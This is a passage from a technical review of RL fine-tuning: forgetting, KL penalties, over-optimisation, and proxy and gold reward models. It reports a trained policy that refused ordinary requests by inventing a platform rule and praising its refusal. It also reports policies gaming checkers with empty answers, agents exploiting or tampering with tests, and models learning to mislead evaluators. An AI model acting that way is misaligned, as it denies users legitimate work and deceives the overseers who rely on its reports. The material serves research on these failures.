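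Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separated the factors more cleanly by training small models to match the predictions of larger ones. They independently varied which model wrote the training text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate. At the lower learning rate, average performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At five times that rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whichever model had written the text. Training on its own text did help the small model generalise to harder arithmetic problems. The experiment used no reward, so it tests the claim about on-policy data but not every difference between SFT and RL.

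The size of the parameter changes may connect these results. On mathematics, *Enough Is as Good as a Feast* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured a total parameter change of 6.5 for SFT, 2.36 for fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, and 0.78 for RL. The RL models also lost less performance when pairs of models trained on different tasks were merged. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) suggests that SFT overwrites what the model learned through RL because SFT's updates are larger, and that RL could overwrite what the model learned through SFT if RL's updates were larger.

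The size of the shift in a model's outputs does not fully determine how much it forgets. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models had almost the same measured shift, but one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. The choice of demonstrations also affects forgetting. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports much broader forgetting when a Gemma model learned from a Qwen model's solutions than when another Qwen model did. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves for a simple classifier that even fully correct demonstrations can cause forgetting if the model also learns the stylistic preferences in them.

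### Protecting abilities outside the reward task

RL may have caused little forgetting in earlier experiments partly because the tests were easy. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train models on a sequence of recent, unfamiliar tasks involving images and text, and the models forgot earlier tasks. The usual KL penalty did not prevent this because it applies only to inputs from the new task.

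They prove that the fall in expected reward on an old task is at most

B · √(H · D / 2)

Here B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token from the old policy to the new one, measured on the old task. With rewards from 0 to 1, 200-token answers and D = 0.001, the upper limit on the loss is about 0.32. A small change per token could therefore cause a large loss, although the actual loss may be smaller. Measuring D requires inputs from the old task, which developers may not have.

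Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, replace the old inputs with random tokens. Their method, content-free anchoring, works as follows:

1. Generate sequences of 2,048 tokens, drawn uniformly from the vocabulary.
2. Run the original model on them once and store the average token vector its predictions imply at each position.
3. During RL, penalise the squared distance between the current model's average vectors and the stored ones. Positions where the original model hesitated between a few plausible tokens get more weight.

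A loss that compares vectors penalizes moving probability between words with similar meanings only slightly. The random text provides inputs on which to compare the two models, though the model learns nothing useful from it. Because abilities share parameters, an update that changes behaviour broadly will tend to change predictions on this text too.

Kumar and colleagues trained models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on navigation, medical images or puzzles, then tested them on ten other abilities. Average scores did not show how badly some abilities were damaged. After ordinary GRPO on medical images, the smallest model's score on its worst-affected test fell by 67.4% relative to the original, while other scores improved. With content-free anchoring, the fall was 0.3%, and the worst fall across all nine combinations of model and task ranged from 0.1% to 9.1%. Every alternative tested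 on all nine combinations had a fall of at least 36% in at least one of them. These alternatives included a KL penalty on prompts from the new task, but the penalty's weight was never above 0.01.

With only 320 anchors, real examples protected the model better than random ones. Random anchors caught up at 640 and then did better on the worst-affected test. The theory in *CFA* also implies that random anchors cannot fully protect abilities close to the new task, because the same changes can help one and harm the other. Text-only models forgot far less to begin with, so they benefited less.

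Another option is to reward the model for retaining what it has already learned. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), a retention reward and a change to how training normalises advantages reduced forgetting from 18.07% to 6.52% on a sequence of image-classification tasks.

### Setting the weight

The most common method is a sweep, which means training with several loss weights and comparing the results. The comparison should include old abilities as well as reward. Joshi and colleagues found that choosing SFT settings by new-task accuracy alone gained 2.2 more points on a science task but lost 7.1 more points elsewhere. Neither the size of the parameter changes nor the loss on the new task predicted severe forgetting.

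Such a sweep can take fairly little compute. Three of the nine categories of old abilities were enough to select the same settings as all nine. One search started with small batches and lowered the learning rate whenever old abilities fell by more than two points. It tried four settings instead of 21 and found the best combination of gain and retention on two tasks. On a third, a bar exam, it fell 2.72 points short.

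A constraint replaces the choice of weight with a choice of acceptable damage. Training maximises reward while keeping the prediction loss below a limit, and adjusts the weight as it goes:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size · (prediction loss − limit))

The weight rises when the loss exceeds the limit and falls otherwise, much as Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to hold a target KL divergence. In the A/B example, keeping A at 10% means a prediction loss of 1.86, which requires a likelihood weight of 0.129 or a KL weight of 0.279. Halving the likelihood weight reduces A to 5.1%, while halving the KL weight reduces it to 0.3%, so an error in the KL weight matters more here.

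The limit can greatly affect how much a method gains. Joshi and colleagues compared methods on the bar exam, allowing old abilities to fall by either two or three points. Self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own answers with guidance from a copy that sees the demonstration, gained 8.6 points under the two-point limit and 18.5 under the three-point limit. SFT gained 7.3 under both.

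Schedules change the weight during training, either by a fixed plan or in response to the model. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) surveys rules that balance SFT and RL based on the model's success rate or uncertainty, and agents' world-model losses can use similar adaptive weights. A high initial weight can keep a model stable while it learns to earn reward, but if training runs long enough, the final weight determines the optimum. In the A/B example, a schedule that ends at zero does not protect A permanently, and how much of A remains depends on when training stops.

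## Measuring over-optimisation

Detecting over-optimisation takes a gold score at many points in training, and human ratings are too slow and expensive for that.

### The gold and proxy design

Gao and colleagues set up the standard experiment:

1. The gold reward model scored pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons.
2. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of these comparisons. The other 10,000 served to test them.
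3. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, was the policy. The researchers optimised it against one proxy at a time.
4. They scored its answers with both reward models and plotted both scores against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

The experiments used two optimisation methods. The first was reinforcement learning with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. The second was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The policy generates n answers, and the answer with the highest proxy score is selected. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000.

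One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, it gave its highest score, 0.90, to an answer about a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34.

### Where gold reward peaks

Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores follow simple curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted formulas are

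- Best-of-n: gold reward = d · (α − β · d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (α − β · log d)

Gold reward is measured relative to the starting policy's average. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method, and this β is not the weight of a KL penalty. A larger β makes the curve turn downward sooner.

Setting the derivative to zero shows that gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. Gold reward then peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 147 answers per prompt to reach. The gain is 1.0 at that point and returns to zero at a KL of 16. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain reaches its peak of 1.36 at a KL of 7.4 and returns to zero at a KL of 55.

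Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing the two methods, because reinforcement learning reaches a much larger KL divergence for the same gain. The two curves look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak gold reward.

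Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, a proxy may go on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then any gain in proxy score raises gold reward by half as much on average, so gold reward would never decline.

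### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gain peaked. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell steadily as proxy size increased. In the example above, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 to 20 and raises the gain at the peak from 1.36 to 1.79.

More comparisons also helped, though the improvement was less regular. Proxies of all sizes were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times made no difference.

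A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the smaller policy and gained less. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. The comparison covered only two policy sizes.

For RLHF, the most important result is that a KL penalty raised proxy reward at any given KL divergence but gave no measurable advantage in gold reward. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same gold-reward curve. In this experiment, the penalty therefore acted like early stopping, and halting an unpenalised run at the right moment would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be especially sensitive to training settings.

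Their formula also suggests that collecting new comparisons during training would help. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, with a fresh proxy each time, the gold reward should rise by β · d · log k. In the example, two rounds would raise it from 1.36 to 2.30. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The researchers tested neither assumption.

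### The same curve without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO and similar losses, even though these have no separate proxy to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, SLiC and IPO. IPO replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one that pushes the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards towards a fixed value. They tried seven values of β for each loss. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

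As the KL divergence grew, the win rate generally rose and then fell. Runs with a weak constraint often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. Correcting for length did not eliminate over-optimisation.

The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which is essentially their best-of-n formula, did about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data don't favour either. The comparison with the original experiment is also inexact, because people labelled the training data but GPT-4 judged the results. Part of the fall in win rates may therefore reflect differences between human and GPT-4 judgements.

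Rafailov and colleagues found that as the preferred answers lost probability, the win rate at first improved and declined only after those answers had become much less likely. Some likelihood displacement therefore accompanied improvement in these runs. Neither the loss nor the share of comparisons that a model ranked correctly was a useful guide to when to stop training.

### How much KL a dataset can support

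Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. Suppose the gold rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the KL budget, and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Then the average gain in gold reward is at most

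σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof combines two limits. First, a policy whose initial choices don't depend on reward can gain at most σ · √(2K) by moving K from its starting point. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about other answers, so on average the policy cannot do better than the best of those 2pM. Once K exceeds the logarithm of 2pM, more optimisation cannot raise the limit.

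The table takes p = 0.01 as an example.

| Comparisons | Largest useful KL | Limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 | 2.9σ |
| 30,000 | 6.4 | 3.6σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.2σ |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 | 4.7σ |

Each tenfold increase in data allows about 2.3 more units of KL but brings a smaller gain than the last. The pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. Aouad and colleagues also prove that some dataset and policy achieve this kind of growth, but their result replaces the logarithm above with log(p√(2M)), and this new term is only 2.0 for 300,000 comparisons.

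They tested the rule with best-of-n sampling and with an idealised form of KL-penalised training that reweights sampled answers, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, with 0.6 billion parameters, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. The two logarithmic rules were practically tied for that proxy, but √(log M) fitted larger proxies better.

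These fits describe the height of the peak. The advice to let the KL budget grow with log M comes from the theory, which puts an upper limit on the gain but does not predict a decline. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested this advice with human preferences or by training a policy.

### Judges that write out their reasoning

A reward model can also be a language model that picks the better of two answers, with or without reasoning first. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) compared the two kinds on creative writing. A 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained on votes on Reddit stories, labelled the data used to train smaller judges. The judges then ranked pairs of new stories from a policy, which was trained on those rankings with DPO.

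On existing stories, judges that reasoned agreed with the gold model more often than judges that only answered, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But policies trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. Across all eight, their peak was higher by an average of 126 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their wins against each other. They also lost less between the peak and the end of training, an average of 60 points compared with 130 for policies trained with reasoning judges. One reasoning judge was a better source of reward after 250 steps of its own training, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than it was later, when its accuracy was higher.

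Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) show in *How to post-train on a surrogate* that accuracy can mislead when a judge is right about typical outputs but overrates a few rare ones. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are bad, and the judge scores them 1 point above the good ones. The judge looks reliable on a random sample. But at a KL weight of 0.1, the tilted distribution multiplies the odds of a bad output by e¹⁰, so 99.6% of outputs are bad. Labelling more typical outputs would rarely expose the mistake, so they propose drawing the outputs to be labelled from a distribution that covers what an optimised policy might produce.

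The ranking of the two kinds of judge is less certain than the gap between accuracy and usefulness. The gold model was an answer-only judge from the same Qwen3 family as the others. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger model compare the best stories from both kinds of training, it chose those from training with answer-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories that the gold model rated highly began with the same line.

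### Are gold models a fair stand-in for people?

A policy can learn to fool the gold model too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. Training with smaller judges that did not reason produced the usual pattern, in which the training reward approached its maximum and the gold score fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

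With judges trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, the gold score kept rising, which would count as success on the usual plot. But the researchers read the outputs of one such policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it refused ordinary requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and added a note praising the refusal. When asked for an essay about habits, it replied that platform policy ruled out writing text. The same strategy also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which rated this policy's creative writing above that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

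Reasoning judges trained only by reinforcement learning, without imitating the gold judge, produced the usual decline. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges this way, so the two sets of results are compatible. The gold score becomes less useful for detecting over-optimisation as the proxy comes to miss more of the same flaws as the gold model.

The same weakness could have affected the original experiment, where the proxy and gold models had the same architecture. For the riddle about holes and water, best-of-30,000 selected an answer about a pothole. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave the sponge answer. Gao and colleagues list correlation between the two models as a limitation, along with the gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

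Human labels are also less consistent than labels from a gold model. In *DualEval* (2026), a public reward model picked the answer that people preferred in 57% to 71% of cases, depending on the subject, and a proprietary one did so in 72% to 88%. Both problems suggest that experiments with gold models may understate over-optimisation. These experiments could also overstate it if a gold model gives good answers low scores merely because they differ from its training data.

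Over-optimisation is certainly not just an artefact of gold models, since human readers saw summaries become less readable when ROUGE was the reward. For small changes to a model, human ratings can even replace the gold model. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, prove that the gain in human-rated quality starts out as

A · √KL + B · KL

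This has the same form as the best-of-n formula, with B in place of −β. A equals √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings times the standard deviation of human-rated quality. If the correlation is 0.5, the first term predicts a gain of 0.22 standard deviations at a KL of 0.1. On summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, the two-term formula predicted gains on held-out items better than the first term alone, but the tests stopped at a KL of 0.1, far short of any peak. In a small experiment with real DPO training, scored by a reward model, the gain was only about half the idealised amount.

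Human evaluators can also be misled. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that evaluators made more errors when judging a model's answers after RLHF, and in particular accepted more wrong ones, even though they earned bonuses for accuracy. Human judgments in these conditions are another proxy, so when the right answer is known, checking against it is a better gold standard.

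### Do automatic checks escape the problem?

When the reward comes from running code, the tests can be too weak. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how weak tests affect training. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 short Python tasks. One version used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred different tests per task.

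The model trained with the original tests earned reward 2,821 times for programs that failed the larger set of tests. An audit found that 47.6% of these programs were actually wrong, rather than failing because of faults in the extra tests. The weak original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, but this did not lead to over-optimisation. The share of undeserved passes did not grow over 400 steps, and on new tasks the model finished only 0.2 points behind the one trained with more tests. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, so training seems to have preserved existing errors rather than taught new ways to exploit the tests.

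This reassurance applies only to small models, short tasks and brief training. Zhang cites an audit of two collections of larger coding tasks, in which 25% to 28.5% of tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Zhang also cites a study of coding agents in which the verification gap widened by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code.

Checks are weaker still when a language model compares the answer with a reference. In November 2026, Lyu, Zhao and Qin examined such checkers for mathematics in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. One checker accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer to 63% of problems. To see which flaws a policy would exploit, they added 14 kinds of empty answer to its fine-tuning data and then trained it with GRPO. In 12 of 36 runs, the policy learned to give empty answers that the checker marked correct.

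The flaw it exploited first was always the one with the highest exposure:

exposure = answers per step × how often the policy gives the empty answer × how often the checker accepts it

With 256 answers per step, an empty answer that the policy gives 2% of the time and the checker accepts 61% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step on average. Another that the policy gives 1% of the time and the checker accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. The first would come to dominate the policy's answers sooner, although the checker is worse at rejecting the second.

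The policy exploited checkers only on hard problems, where an accepted empty answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so GRPO gives it a large weight. A checker's overall accuracy again predicted exploitation poorly: in a direct comparison on hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate of two checkers in all three runs and the less accurate one in one run. Without planted answers, Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation within 300 steps, because this small policy almost never produced such answers by itself.

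Agents that can act on their surroundings have more ways to cheat. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites evidence that coding agents often exploit the tests when given impossible tasks, which they cannot pass legitimately. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) makes cheating measurable in ordinary tasks by planting loopholes, such as a hidden file with the solution, and using a program to record whether the agent uses them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies this method to command-line tasks.

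One remedy for over-optimisation is to use demonstrations in the reward. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), models solved number puzzles in a setting where they could tamper with their own tests, and hidden tests supplied the gold reward. The method added a second reward from a network trained to distinguish the model's outputs from demonstrations. The resulting models were almost as accurate as models trained directly on the hidden tests, and they cheated very little, even though 10% of the demonstrations cheated. This is probably because once cheating becomes much more common in the model's outputs than in the demonstrations, the network can use it to identify the model's outputs, which lowers the model's reward.

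*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that earlier work had added a learned preference model or a language-model judge for instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format. This makes it harder for the policy to follow an instruction literally while ignoring the request, but it also gives the policy a learned proxy to exploit.

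## Why staying close to a predictive model can fail

The KL penalty is meant to keep a policy to outputs that its reward model still scores accurately, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it did no better than stopping training early. One reason may be that a small KL divergence still allows large changes in the probability of rare outputs. The reference model can also be wrong about what people would do.

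### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

Suppose one output has a probability of 10⁻⁸ under the reference model, a proxy reward of 10,000 and no real value, while the other outputs earn about 0. A policy that produces it 1% of the time, and otherwise copies the reference model, raises expected proxy reward by 100. Its KL divergence from the reference model is

0.01 · ln(0.01 / 10⁻⁸) + 0.99 · ln 0.99 ≈ 0.138 − 0.010 ≈ 0.13 nats

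The output has become a million times as probable, but the KL term uses only the logarithm of that ratio, and the loss multiplies this term by 0.01.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have a huge proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference model, but no more true reward than that model. Heavy-tailed means that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. For example, if the probability of a reward falls with the square of its size, a reward of a million has a probability of 10⁻¹² under the reference model. A policy that produces it 0.01% of the time adds 100 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.0017 nats. With a light tail, where the probability of a reward above t is e⁻ᵗ, adding 100 requires at least 95 nats.

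The proof shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. In the first example, the KL-penalised optimum gives the worthless output more than half the probability whenever β is below about 540, but a million answers sampled from the reference model have only a 1% chance of including that output. Kwa and colleagues expect that in ordinary penalised training, reward and divergence would more likely grow together, which could still bring real improvement. They think failure is more likely under a fixed cap on KL.

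A bounded reward, such as the 0/1 reward in RLVR, rules out this failure. But clipping an unbounded reward can cause other problems. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

The penalty can work when tails are light. Kwa and colleagues assume that the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error, that the true reward and the error are both light-tailed, and that the true reward has no upper limit. They prove that the optimal policy's true reward then rises without limit as β approaches zero.

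Independence is a strong condition. In one of their examples, true reward has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the average, and has an error with standard deviation 2 for the ordinary outputs in between. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, but a proxy score above 6 is still about a million times more likely to come from an ordinary output with a large positive error than from one whose true reward is that high.

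To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. So were the smaller model's scores for random tokens, but the larger model's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring text found nothing that raised reward enough to justify the added KL divergence. Using the best result 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of divergence and raised average reward by about 0.02. With the same divergence, a policy could produce only the best one in 600,000 of the chat model's answers.

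The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it could have missed extreme rewards. But if reward models are usually light-tailed, heavy tails do not explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that error and true reward are not independent, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse.

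### Predictors that cannot rule things out

Heavy-tailed rewards would be a problem even if the predictive model predicted people perfectly. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) studies imperfect predictive models. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 1% and the policy copies the model exactly. The KL divergence from people to the model is only 0.01, and the policy's KL penalty is zero. But the divergence from the policy to people is infinite, because the policy sometimes takes an action that people never take.

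An ideal Bayesian predictor is bound to leave openings of this kind. It considers every computable explanation of the behaviour in its data and gives more weight to explanations that a shorter program can express. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any explanation of human behaviour that fits the data. Make a variant with one added rule: after a certain event that has never happened before, act to maximise reward.
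2. The original and the variant have made the same predictions so far, so the data cannot favour either.
3. The variant needs a longer program. If the rule takes 20 extra bits, the variant has 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original's weight.
4. Once the event happens, a policy can follow the rule at a total KL cost of at most about 20 · ln 2, or 14 nats, however long it continues.

The 20 bits are only an illustration, but the divergence from the predictive model stays small whenever the event and the reward are simple to describe. More training data helps very slowly, because it rules out only events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

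Language models are not ideal Bayesian predictors, so the experiment tested the more modest claim that a policy with a small KL divergence can steer a language model into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. Mixtral, an open-weight model, wrote a student's side of a conversation, and a policy built on the same model wrote the teacher's. The reward for each student reply was its positivity, which a sentiment classifier scored from 0 to 1. The policy had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens.

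The policy learned to make the teacher say nothing. The student then often said nothing either, and each empty reply received a neutral reward of 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies and so more reward. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, because after that silence was the predictable continuation and added little. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty turns were at least as common, although the average divergence per token was lower. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching better than that of the 10-nat policies in 85% of comparisons, and better than that of the 20-nat policies in 89%.

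A budget of 10 nats is enough to switch completely to behaviour that the original model shows in one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real transcripts are silent even that often, but they did not measure it. The experiment also leaves part of the theory untested. Silence is a simple behaviour, so the fact that it fits within a small budget does not show that reward-seeking in general is simple enough to fit too.

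The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible explanation of human behavior gives it. Suppose one explanation gives three actions probabilities of 90%, 10% and 0%, and another gives them 70%, 20% and 10%. The imitator gives them 70%, 10% and 0%, and asks a person for help the remaining 20% of the time. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the imitator never takes an action with higher probability than a person would. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as one relative to people.

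In theory, requests for help become rare over time. But Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute such an imitator for a language model, so they could not test it. The method could also prevent a system from using good strategies that people would not think of.

### Proxies that correlate only under familiar behaviour

Developers usually choose a proxy because it matches what they want under the behaviour they have in mind. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) accordingly defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. It defines reward hacking as what occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

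In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed was a good proxy for short journey times as long as the automated cars drove much as people do. After optimisation, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved faster while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any policy that visits only states and actions the base policy can reach,

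true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Each gain is measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. χ² is the chi-squared divergence. It is the ratio of the new policy's frequency for each state-action pair to the base policy's, averaged over the pairs the new policy visits, minus 1.

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and χ² = 1, true reward must rise by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is negative, so true reward may not improve. The bound holds because the part of the proxy unrelated to true reward has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) under the base policy, and changing the policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ².

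Chi-squared divergence (χ²) rises sharply when a rare output becomes much more likely. In the example of the worthless output with a reward of 10,000, KL was 0.13, but χ² is 0.01²/10⁻⁸, or 10,000. Suppose this output is the proxy's only error, and true reward is unrelated to it and has a standard deviation of 1. Then r is 0.71 and the bound on true gain is zero, so the bound correctly does not guarantee any improvement.

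The theorem suggests weighting a √χ² penalty by √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, but developers would have to estimate r from samples. Ten thousand samples would almost certainly miss an output with a probability of 10⁻⁸, so r would appear to be 1 and the recommended weight would be zero.

Other theoretical work also points to chi-squared. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that a reward model's average error on a policy's outputs is at most its root-mean-square error on its training distribution times √(1 + χ²). At χ² = 3 this bound is twice the training error, and at 10,000 it is about 100 times. They also analyse the common shortcut of clipping the log-ratio in the KL penalty to stabilise training. Past the clipping limit, the penalty stops growing even if the policy makes an output still more probable.

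Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study Rényi divergences in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. The order-2 Rényi divergence equals ln(1 + χ²). They prove that limiting a Rényi divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, where limiting KL can fail to do so. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold reward better aligned than KL penalties did.

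### Actions or visited states?

The usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies choose in each state, but in a long task, small differences in action can lead to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a policy that chose insulin doses and was trained on a proxy reward that emphasised the cost of insulin. It tended to give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so its actions looked similar, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee a minimum improvement in true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the whole answer counts as one action, so comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visited states.

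The table shows median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose values are in thousands. The RLHF column uses the score from a larger reward model in place of true reward.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
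| χ², actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | n/a |
| χ², states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | n/a |

In the glucose task, nearly all the benefit came from comparing visited states, and replacing KL with chi-squared added little. In RLHF, chi-squared's lead of 0.13 is smaller than the spread of 0.27 between the KL runs. Chi-squared had its clearest advantage in a small grid world where a robot could stand in a sprinkler that made every tomato plant look watered. There, chi-squared on states and actions scored 9.17 and KL scored 6.86. Each score is for the penalty weight that gave the most true reward, but a developer could not measure true reward in practice.

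### Pessimistic reward models

If the reward model gives low scores to answers that its data do not support, the policy may not need a penalty. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, first train an ordinary reward model, then fine-tune it with the loss

[average reward of best-of-64 answers − average reward of reference answers] + c · (likelihood loss on human comparisons)

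At each step, the current reward model chooses the best of 64 sampled answers, and the first term lowers the scores of these chosen answers relative to the scores of the reference policy's answers. The second term stops the reward model from lowering scores in ways that contradict the human comparisons. The SFT term in regularised preference optimisation is also based on pessimism, but here pessimism is applied to the reward model without constraining the policy.

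Researchers trained 1-billion-parameter summarisation models with PPO on each reward, and a larger language model compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL | Win rate without penalty | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

A policy can move 114 nats from its reference model and still write good summaries. But the best result without a penalty was only 0.6 points above the ordinary method, so pessimism served as a substitute for the KL penalty but barely improved on it. The gain was larger when the task was to continue film reviews positively. The pessimistic method scored 98.3 for positive sentiment, compared with 91.8 for ordinary RLHF and 95.0 for DPO.

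The same tests included a version of DPO with a chi-squared penalty. It scored about the same as DPO on summaries (39.2% against 38.8%) and lower on film reviews (92.8 against 95.0). These results, too, suggest that chi-squared's theoretical advantage over KL makes little difference in ordinary single-answer training.

### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

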